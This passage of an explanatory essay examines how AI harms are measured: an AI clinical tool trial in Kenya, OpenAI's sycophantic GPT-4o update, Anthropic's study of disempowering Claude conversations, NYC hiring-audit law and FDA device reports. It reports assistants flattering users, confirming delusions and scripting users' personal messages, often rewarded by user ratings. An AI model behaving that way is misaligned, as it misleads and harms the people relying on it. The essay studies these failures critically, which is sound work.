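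The reviewers' judgements have a similar weakness, because the reviewers saw only the notes. AI Consult encouraged clinicians to write more, so some of the apparent improvement may be better record-keeping. That could explain much of the 32% fall in errors in taking patients' histories, but it explains the fall in wrong prescriptions less convincingly. Grading by two OpenAI models showed reductions in treatment errors of 19% and 22%, both larger than the reduction the doctors found. Korom and colleagues suggest Goodhart's law as a possible reason, since a language model had already influenced the notes that these models graded. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees were among the researchers.

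### Fewer errors and similar recovery

Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit. Of those who answered, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This does not contradict the fall in errors. Most people who visit a primary care clinic soon recover, even if they receive the wrong treatment. The tool prevented a treatment error in about 7.2% of visits. Suppose each of those errors would have raised the patient's risk of still feeling ill by seven percentage points. The overall difference would then be:

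0.072 × 0.07 = 0.005, or half a percentage point

To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference they observed, the researchers would have needed answers from about 24,000 patients in each group, and they had fewer than 8,000. Only 39% of patients answered the call, so the results could also be misleading if the sickest patients were less likely to answer.

Other measures of what patients did afterwards were even harder to interpret. Of the patients who received drugs that reviewers judged inappropriate, 7.9% sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate drugs. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients who expected medicine were satisfied when they got it, whether or not they needed it. A clinic that treated a lack of further visits as a sign of good care could therefore reward unnecessary prescriptions.

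Penda staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, and reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had created a new risk. But the reporting was passive, so it could have missed less obvious harm.

### The later randomized trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested the tool again with a patient outcome, treatment failure, as the main measure. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. The researchers phoned patients on days 3 and 14 and lost touch with only about 1% of them. Independent Kenyan doctors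 judged the reported events without knowing which group the patient was in.

| Measure | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) |
| Death or hospitalization | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |
| Correct antibiotic decision for fever | 61 of 145 (42%) | 79 of 170 (46%) |
| Median satisfaction score | 4 | 4 |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI, but after adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated lower odds of failure with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment mattered because the groups had different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and only 401 to the other. According to the adjusted analysis, the tool could have prevented up to 13 failures per 1,000 patients or caused one extra.

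As in the earlier study, reviewers preferred the notes of clinicians who had the tool. The odds of rating their diagnosis or treatment plan more highly were about 70% greater. The University of Birmingham, which helped run the trial, led with this result in its announcement, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, and put the lack of a clear effect on patients in the line below. The antibiotic figures are a reason for caution, because better-rated treatment plans did not come with detectably better prescribing for fever. But that comparison covered only 315 patients, so it could have missed a modest improvement.

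The tool's effect also depended on whether clinicians followed its advice. The doctors reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 20% of cases and ignored it in 23%.

The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures but not a smaller benefit. It may also have ended too early to detect some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) described a clinical officer who, after the tool checked her work, listened to an infant's heart and heard a sign of a defect that a specialist confirmed. She said that on any other day she would have sent the child home. If she had, the child might well have seemed fine two weeks later, and the trial would have recorded no treatment failure.

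Deaths and hospital stays are less ambiguous outcomes, but they are rare in primary care. The researchers estimated that detecting a modest difference in them would take more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend the trial.

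## User ratings and harmful conversations with chat assistants

The researchers in Kenya could phone patients two weeks after a visit, but companies that run general chat assistants usually don't know what users did after a conversation. They rely instead on signs of approval, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two answers shown side by side, and how often people come back.

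Developers use these signals to train and test the assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. Developers first train a model on examples of good answers. The model then answers many prompts, and developers score the answers and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several *reward signals*, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Before a release, OpenAI also runs an A/B test on a small number of users and compares ratings, preferences and usage patterns.

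User approval is a reasonable proxy for answer quality on some requests. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula can try it, and a thumbs-down probably means that it failed. Approval is less reliable when someone asks whether they were right to shout at their sister, because they can't easily check the answer and most people prefer agreement to criticism. A model trained on such ratings may become *sycophantic*, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as single-mindedly pursuing human approval, often through flattery or excessive agreement.

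Whether this happens depends on how much weight the ratings have. In an invented example, a user asks for an opinion on a bad business plan, and developers score two possible answers from 0 to 1.

| | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary reward signal | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| User rating | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Combined score if ratings count for 30% | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Combined score if ratings count for 60% | 0.68 | 0.74 |

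Training favours the honest answer as long as user ratings count for less than half of the score. If two teams each propose a signal based on user ratings, with a weight of 30%, either change would look safe when tested alone, but together they would raise the weight of ratings to 60% and make the model flatter people.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that was meant to improve the default personality of ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

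OpenAI published two explanations of why an update made GPT‑4o more sycophantic. The shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The longer one, from May 2, adds that the update introduced a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes involving ChatGPT's memory of its users and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company called this an early assessment and did not report how much each change contributed, so the ratings signal is a likely but unproven cause.

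Before release, the new version generally did well in tests on fixed sets of prompts, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching emotional reliance, but its release checks included no test for sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users.

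OpenAI had to choose between favourable figures and a few testers' impressions, and it released the update. It later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test had much the same weakness as Bing's, because the more sycophantic version will look better if users reward flattery.

OpenAI watched early usage and user feedback for two days and concluded by Sunday, April 27, that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI did not estimate in either account how many people had acted on the model's advice or come to harm. It also gave no figures for the A/B test, so outsiders cannot tell how strongly users preferred the sycophantic version.

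OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some versions early, and treat behavioural faults such as deception as reasons to block a release. It said it would block a release based on testers' judgement even if the A/B results looked good. Relying on that judgement may prove more useful than the sycophancy tests, which can only detect a fault that OpenAI already knows about.

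### Return visits as a measure of success

OpenAI also promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would help detect advice that people later regret. But a user who is still pleased with a false belief a month later would count as satisfied.

Evaluators can also look beyond users' first reactions by measuring return visits, and Kohavi and colleagues recommended a similar measure for search engines. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Meta predict such engagement before any user has tried a new version of a chat assistant.

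A classifier trained on logged conversations predicts whether a user will start a new session within six hours. Two versions of the assistant are compared on their answers to 4,832 fixed cases, mostly points in past conversations where a good or bad answer could make a real difference. The classifier scores the answers, and the difference between the two versions' average scores is converted into a forecast of what a seven-day A/B test would show about engagement.

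The forecasts were fairly accurate. The researchers checked them against 113 comparisons from eight experiments that ran after the method was fixed. The forecasts never predicted a rise where the experiment found a clear fall, or the reverse, whereas the classifier's raw scores did so 31 times. The forecasts' F1 score, which combines the share of predicted changes that proved right with the share of real changes detected, was 81%, compared with 34% for the raw scores. However, the researchers had not fixed their analysis plan in advance.

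Li and colleagues caution that a badly chosen label produces "a precise score for the wrong construct". Their own construct is engagement, and they did not test whether the users who came back were better off. Someone may return within six hours because the assistant was useful, because its first answer failed, or because they are anxious and cannot stop asking for reassurance. In customer service, a quick return suggests that the problem is still unsolved, but Li and colleagues count it in the assistant's favour.

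The researchers use the forecasts to choose among versions of a model and to adjust its standing instructions, so if the measure rewards dependence, that could influence which assistant people get. An A/B test that measured only engagement would not correct this, because it would reward dependence too.

### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

To find out whether conversations are harmful, researchers have to look at what people and assistants write to each other. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,499,397 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

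They define a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Because a transcript seldom shows what someone values, the researchers mainly measured *disempowerment potential*, meaning that a conversation could plausibly lead to one of these results.

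Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each of these from "none" to "severe" for three types of distortion. Software also grouped and summarized similar conversations so that the researchers could study patterns without reading users' private chats. Anthropic published approximate rates in a summary of the study.

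| Type of distortion | Example of a severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The assistant confirms a delusion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement | The user trusts only the assistant's moral guidance | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

In one group of severe cases, users believed that relatives, colleagues or government agencies were persecuting them. The assistant treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, with replies such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". In other conversations, users asked what to write to a romantic interest, and the assistant wrote each message and told them how many hours to wait before sending it.

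Users typically asked for this kind of help and rarely objected to the answers. Most of the potential for reality distortion came from the assistant agreeing with what users already believed, and it rarely made things up outright. Anthropic argues that less sycophantic models would solve only part of the problem, because some people would still hand their decisions over to an assistant.

### How reliable the classification is

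To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations for the three types of distortion and for four risk factors, such as the user's vulnerability, producing 350 labels. Opus 4.5 matched 74% of the labels exactly and was within one level on 96%.

The 96% figure is less impressive than it sounds because, on a four-level scale, software that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every label except "severe". Only one person labelled the conversations, so the test does not measure how often two people would agree about what counts as disempowering.

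The published rates could be too low, because in a separate test the screening step wrongly removed about 12% of the conversations that the full classifier would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. They could also be too high, because severe cases are so rare that even one false alarm per 1,000 conversations would outnumber them. Sharma and colleagues present their results as a broad picture rather than as precise estimates.

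The rates also depend on what else people use Claude for. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one type of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Software development made up roughly 40% of all conversations. If more programmers started using Claude, the overall rate would fall even if Claude were no safer for anyone else.

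Even a low rate can involve many people. The researchers calculate that an assistant with Claude's rate and 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential for reality distortion. They expect rates to differ between assistants, so this figure is only an illustration. It also counts conversations rather than people, and one person may have several in a day.

### Evidence that users acted

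The researchers also looked for *actualized* disempowerment, meaning signs in the same conversation that a user had adopted a false belief, or had acted on the assistant's advice and regretted it. They found signs of actualized reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations (about 720) and of actualized action distortion in 0.018% (about 270). They found no signs of actualized value judgement distortion.

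Some users who had adopted conspiracy theories ended relationships or sent confrontational messages. Financial losses and legal trouble also appear in the summaries. Other users sent partners or relatives messages that the assistant had drafted, and some of these users later wrote that they should have listened to their own intuition.

Sharma and colleagues think the rates are probably a lower bound, because many people who regret a message will never return to the same conversation to say so. However, they could test their classifiers for actualized distortion on only a handful of real examples, and nobody confirmed the users' accounts.

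The study also cannot establish how much of the damage Claude caused. A person with a delusion might have confronted the neighbours anyway, and transcripts do not show what would have happened without Claude or with an assistant that questioned the belief.

### Ratings before and after regret

Anthropic keeps most conversations for a limited time but keeps those with user ratings longer. Researchers classified more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs-up more often than average for all three types of distortion. The pattern was consistent across topics, so it is not simply due to people rating personal conversations higher than failed attempts at coding.

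Conversations received a thumbs-up less often than average when there were signs that users had acted on the advice or adopted the assistant's value judgements. In cases of reality distortion, however, users who had adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations more favourably than average.

Ratings fell partly because of how the researchers identified these cases. They often recognized action distortion by the user's expressions of regret, and someone who has just written "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to click thumbs-up. The result for value judgements is weaker still, because the researchers had found no genuine examples to test that classifier on.

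The exception for false beliefs is therefore the more informative result. It suggests that a company cannot find the people in this group through bad ratings, because they don't think anything went wrong.

For the other types, ratings depend heavily on when users give them. Suppose an assistant drafts a difficult message for each of 1,000 people, and 800 of them immediately give it a thumbs-up. A week later, 250 of those 800 regret sending the message, but only 20 change their rating. The company records an approval rate of 78%. If everyone had rated the message a week later, and nobody else had changed their mind, the rate would have been 55%.

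The main comparison has limits too. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more cautious answer. Users who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

The last problem makes it hard to interpret the study's finding that moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common in rated conversations over the year. The rise was sharpest around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released two new models, but it continued over several months. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or the models may have become more agreeable.

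The share of disempowering conversations may also have risen because other complaints became rarer. If 50 of 1,000 rated conversations are disempowering and 500 are complaints about faulty answers, the disempowering share is 5%. If better models halve those complaints, the share rises to 6.7% (50 of 750), although the number of disempowering conversations hasn't changed.

### The test of a preference model

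Companies often train a *preference model* to predict which answers people prefer, and use its predictions as a reward signal. Sharma and colleagues tested whether a preference model that Anthropic trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers would encourage disempowerment.

The researchers wrote 3,600 artificial conversations with the help of Claude and kept the 360 most likely to draw a disempowering reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated 32 replies to each, and Opus 4.5 judged which of them supported disempowerment. The researchers then used *best-of-N sampling*, which takes N replies and keeps the one the preference model scores highest. A larger N selects more strongly for replies that the preference model scores highly.

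As N increased, the share of disempowering replies neither rose substantially, as one might have expected from the thumbs-up data, nor fell. This is reassuring about one company's preference model, but it does not apply to a reward signal built directly from users' clicks, like the one OpenAI added in April 2025.

Some of the researchers' examples also raise doubts about what the test measured. In one, a tired user who had not eaten all day asked the assistant to "just decide for me" whether to keep working. In one reply, the assistant told the user to eat something at once and then work for 45 minutes. In the other, it gave much the same advice but added that the user knew their own situation best. Opus 4.5 classified the first reply as disempowering, and the preference model scored it much higher than the second. Many people would also prefer the first reply, since the user had asked for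 a decision and the stakes were low.

The researchers acknowledge that the judgements were noisy and sometimes depended only on whether a reply included a phrase like "you know best". If a company used this standard to train a model to avoid disempowerment, the model might give the same instructions and just add such a phrase.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of ChatGPT's weekly users who show signs of serious distress when they use it. Sharma and colleagues cite more than 800 million weekly users that month, so the shares can be roughly converted into numbers of people.

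| Possible sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs, so adding the rows would count some people more than once. OpenAI also warns that small changes in method can greatly alter the estimates, and that its software can't find enough of the real cases without raising some false alarms.

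These figures do not measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed. Some people have suicidal thoughts whether or not they use a chatbot, and ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so many of them will mention such thoughts. A conversation that persuades someone to call a friend counts the same as one that makes them feel worse. If ChatGPT became better at helping people in a crisis, more of them might turn to it, and the figures would rise.

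Emotional attachment is closer to an effect of the product, since nobody can become attached to ChatGPT without using it. But a lonely person may find comfort in it without harming the rest of their life. OpenAI's category is meant to cover attachment that comes at the expense of a user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations, and conversations alone give only limited evidence of such harm.

OpenAI also estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced replies that fell short of its guidelines by 65% in conversations about suicide or severe mental illness, and by about 80% in those about emotional reliance. In difficult conversations, clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from the older GPT-4o, depending on the topic.

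The clinicians agreed with each other on 71–77% of replies, so their judgments are an uncertain standard. OpenAI did not publish how common bad replies had been in ordinary use before the update. A 65% reduction could therefore mean a fall from 20% of these conversations to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%. Neither comparison checked how the users were doing afterwards.

OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models, which partly addresses the gap that the GPT-4o episode exposed. It built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the error rates are useful for comparing models but do not show how often ordinary users get a bad reply.

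### Harm that builds up over long conversations

Tests with short exchanges can miss problems that appear only later in a conversation. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages it might give an answer that violates its safety rules.

Length would increase the risk even if the safeguards never weakened. Suppose each reply to a person in crisis has a 99.5% chance of being safe, regardless of what came before. The chance that every reply is safe is:

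5 replies: 0.995⁵ = 98%

200 replies: 0.995²⁰⁰ = 37%

A test of single replies would find a failure rate of 0.5%, but almost two thirds of the long conversations would include at least one unsafe reply. If safeguards also weaken as a conversation continues, the share would be higher.

Many of the severe groups of conversations in the Claude study involved dozens of exchanges, and some involved more than 200. In most conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion, the problem escalated as the user built on each confirmation. The pattern was steadier for value judgements and actions, where users kept coming back for another verdict or script.

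A test of single replies would probably miss much of the harm that builds up over a conversation. Agreeing that a colleague's behaviour seems odd may be harmless, but the same reply is dangerous if it is the thirtieth time the assistant has confirmed a user's belief in a conspiracy. Anthropic says that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns across them. Its study also treated each conversation separately, so it could not detect someone who became more isolated over months of short chats.

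OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a separate model that writes short notes about earlier signs of danger, which ChatGPT can use in later conversations if there is a serious safety concern. In OpenAI's tests, safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% when the signs of danger were spread over separate conversations.

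These gains are relative, and the starting point wasn't published, so a 50% improvement could mean that safe responses rose from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%. The tests also used conversations designed to resemble dangerous situations, and the simulated patients in Bean and colleagues' study are a reason to be careful about assuming that real people would behave the same way.

### Trials of chatbot use and wellbeing

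Randomized trials can test whether chatbots change how people feel or behave. Sharma and colleagues cite two 2025 trials of sustained use, one by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues and the other by Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues. Neither found a clear long-term benefit for users' wellbeing or psychosocial health. According to the second paper's title, people readily follow personal advice from AI, but it does not improve their wellbeing.

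This weakens users' approval as evidence that personal advice helps them. But a lack of benefit is not harm, and people may value advice for reasons a wellbeing questionnaire does not measure, such as getting a difficult letter written.

Sharma and colleagues also cite more direct evidence about sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that people who had talked to a sycophantic model about a real conflict were less willing to repair the relationship. Willingness is only a proxy for what people go on to do, but the result concerns the effect of how the model responded, which the ratings and transcripts from Claude could not isolate.

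Trials of ordinary size are poor at detecting rare, severe harms. Suppose chatbot use caused a severe delusion in one of every 1,000 users. A trial that gave a chatbot to 1,000 people would have a 37% chance of including no such case (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.37). If one or two cases did occur, the researchers could not tell whether the chatbot was responsible, because a few people develop delusions without using one. The average wellbeing score would hardly change in either case.

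## What regulators learn from complaints and incident reports

Regulators can look for harms that are too rare for a trial to detect, because they oversee everyone who uses a product. But they often learn of a harm only when somebody reports it. New York City relies mainly on complaints to enforce its law on hiring software, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies heavily on reports from manufacturers and hospitals to follow medical devices after they go on sale. As with insurance appeals and consumer complaints, the number of reports depends on three things:

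reports = people affected by the system × share of them harmed × share of harms reported

The regulator usually knows only the number of reports. Ten reports could come from a group of 1,000 people if 10% of them (100 people) were harmed and 10% of those reported it. They could also come from a group of 100,000 people if 1% of them (1,000 people) were harmed and 1% of those reported it.

### The bias audit in Local Law 144

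New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It covers software that scores, ranks or classifies candidates for a job or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website and notify candidates that it uses the tool.

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) requires the auditor to calculate a selection rate for each sex and each racial or ethnic group. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the rate of the most selected group, which gives the *impact ratio*. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women:

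men's selection rate: 50 ÷ 100 = 0.50

women's selection rate: 40 ÷ 100 = 0.40

women's impact ratio: 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80

Under the *four-fifths rule*, federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. This is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 complies with it by publishing the figure, although other discrimination laws still apply.

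Some tools give each candidate a score and leave the cut-off to the employer. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which can hide a disparity among the top candidates. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 and 16 of them are men, it has selected 16% of the men and 4% of the women.

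An impact ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool picks good candidates. Software that chose people at random would have ratios close to 1 while rejecting many of the best applicants. Because the law requires figures only for sex, race and ethnicity, an audit can miss discrimination based on age or disability.

The data behind the ratios are often incomplete. Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits published up to November 2024, and 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants. In the example above, suppose another 25 applicants were all women but did not give their sex. If the tool rejected all 25, the women's true selection rate would be 40 of 125 and their impact ratio 0.64. If it advanced all 25, the ratio would be 1.04.

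When the researchers did the same calculation for the published audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group, and the share fell to 28% when they assumed these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others.

An employer may also post an audit with little or no data on its own applicants, because the rules let auditors pool data from several employers. If there is too little real data, auditors can use test data instead. Gerchick and colleagues found auditors who had generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Such scores cannot be used to assess how the tool treats real people.

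### Employers who publish no audit

The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's rules limit this to employers who rely on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule a different conclusion. Two employers using the same software could therefore differ on whether they need an audit, and outsiders can't check either employer's answer without knowing how it makes decisions.

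In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tried to measure employers' compliance by searching their websites. In late 2023, 155 students searched the sites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checking the results and asking employers for corrections, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both.

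Of the 391 employers, 18 (about 5%) had published audits, but this was not the compliance rate, because nobody knew how many of the 391 the law covered. If it covered 20, including those 18, 90% of covered employers had published an audit, compared with 6% if it covered 300. An employer without an audit might not use a tool the law covers, might have decided that the law didn't apply, or might be breaking it. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

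The audits that employers publish are probably not typical. In the 2024 study, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, and perhaps most, of the tools on the market fell below that level. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer has a reason to keep a low ratio private, because a rejected applicant could use it in a discrimination case that costs far more than the city's fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

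Gerchick and colleagues' later results look much worse, since 53% of their audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings are compatible, because one is a share of ratios and the other a share of audits. The 13 different reports in the earlier study contained about 30 ratios each. If 2.3% of ratios are low and they occur at random, about half of such reports will contain at least one:

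1 − 0.977³⁰ = 0.50

The later study had no better way of finding employers that published nothing. It found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. It cites an industry report that more than 98% of these companies used applicant-tracking software, but much of that software may fall outside the law.

### Two counts from the same 32 companies

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which later proposed New York's chatbot rules, also enforces Local Law 144. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the department's enforcement system from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

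Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department had received very few complaints and had not looked into why. To complain, a rejected applicant has to suspect that software played a part in the decision, know that the city has a law about it, and reach the right office. The Comptroller's staff tested the last step by calling 311, the city's public hotline. 75% of their calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

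The small number of complaints is therefore almost no evidence that employers obey the law. Fixing the hotline would help people who already want to complain, but not the presumably much larger group who do not know that a tool rejected them.

The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and whether companies had posted the results properly.

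The Comptroller attributed the department's low count to its methods. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which could have helped with the statistics. A reviewer who checks only that a company has posted an audit will find fewer problems than one who also asks where the data came from.

Fewer than 17 of the 32 companies may have broken the law, because one company may account for several of the potential violations in the higher count, and some may turn out not to be violations. The 32 companies are also a poor sample of employers, because they came from lists of published audits compiled at Cornell University and by the American Civil Liberties Union. An employer that illegally published no audit could not appear in either count.

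The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, stronger reviews of bias audits, and interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations without them, or fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. Without that work, the department will have difficulty knowing whether non-compliance is widespread.

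Sources disagree about whether the department can investigate on its own initiative. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives it no such power, but Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller found the law allows proactive enforcement. Timko and Schmidt's company sells bias audits, so it would gain from stricter enforcement. The law firm WilmerHale notes that the department's commissioner can issue subpoenas and that the city has expanded its budget and staff. The firm advises companies to list their hiring tools before the department contacts them.

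New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees. The study could produce evidence about outcomes, which the bias audits lack. However, applicants who were never hired may have the most to complain about, and a study of employees could miss them.

Since January 2026, Illinois law has banned the use of AI in employment decisions if the effect is discriminatory, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). A very low impact ratio could therefore be evidence of a violation in Illinois, while publishing the ratio satisfies Local Law 144 in New York.

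### What the FDA receives

The FDA collects reports about medical devices in a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Manufacturers, importers and hospitals have to file reports, and doctors and patients can do so voluntarily.

A manufacturer must normally report to the FDA within 30 days of learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause one if it happened again. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and they generally report serious injuries only to the manufacturer. They do not have to report malfunctions that injured nobody.

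A report identifies the device, describes what happened and gives some details about the patient. It omits how many other patients doctors treated with the same device without trouble. Hardian Health's *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?* adds that the FDA clearly defines a serious adverse event but not a less serious one, so hospitals may disagree about whether a minor problem belongs in the database.

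These rules work best when a device visibly fails. If an infusion pump stops or a surgical instrument breaks, the staff know which device failed. A wrong prediction is harder to recognize. FDA regulations define a malfunction as a failure to meet the device's specifications or otherwise perform as intended, and a predictive model can make many mistakes while still meeting its specifications.

Suppose a company sells software that detects 85% of fractures on X-rays, and a doctor who trusts it sends home a patient whose fracture it missed. If the patient suffered a serious injury as a result, the hospital could have to report the case even though the software performed as advertised and the doctor made the final decision, because the rules include devices that only contributed to the harm. But someone would first have to connect the injury with the software. If the patient goes to another hospital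 two weeks later, the staff there may see that a doctor missed the fracture without knowing that the software missed it too.

One such report would also be weak evidence about whether the software is good enough, since any detector misses some cases. Wong and colleagues compared the alerts from Epic's sepsis model with the records of all patients, including those for whom no alert had appeared, and found that the model missed two thirds of cases.

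In *General Framework Governing Marketed AI/ML Medical Devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined the reports on about 950 devices with AI functions that the FDA had approved from 2010 to 2023. They describe their study as the first systematic assessment of how the agency monitors such devices on the market, and they concluded that the existing system was not adequate for judging whether the devices are safe and effective.

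### Injuries in AI-assisted sinus surgery

A report may describe a clear injury but leave the role of AI uncertain. In *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), Reuters investigated the TruDi Navigation System, which surgeons use to treat chronic sinusitis. Its maker, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added a machine-learning algorithm to the software.

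Reports of problems with a sinus surgery system rose from eight before the addition of AI to 100 afterward, according to Tom's Hardware's *Adding AI to sinus surgery system saw malfunctions rocket*. Patients have sued, some describing severe injuries, including strokes. Tom's Hardware cautions that the FDA reports are incomplete and do not prove that AI was to blame.

Ground News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* summarizes the coverage and includes a response from Integra LifeSciences, which now owns Acclarent. The company said the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi, and that there is "no credible evidence" linking the AI to injuries. The plaintiffs allege that Acclarent lowered its safety standards.

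Whether a rise from eight reports to 100 is alarming depends on how many operations surgeons performed with each version. The operation counts below are invented.

| | Operations | Reports | Reports per 1,000 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 2,000 | 8 | 4 |
| With AI, if use grew to 12.5 times as much | 25,000 | 100 | 4 |
| With AI, if use doubled | 4,000 | 100 | 25 |

The rate of reports is unchanged in the second row and more than six times as high in the third. The higher rate would not prove that injuries had become more common, because people may have started to report a larger share of them. If they reported 8% of problems before the change and 50% after it, the true rate would be 50 problems per 1,000 operations in both periods (4 ÷ 0.08 and 25 ÷ 0.50). Lawsuits can raise the share reported, since they alert manufacturers to injuries that nobody had reported.

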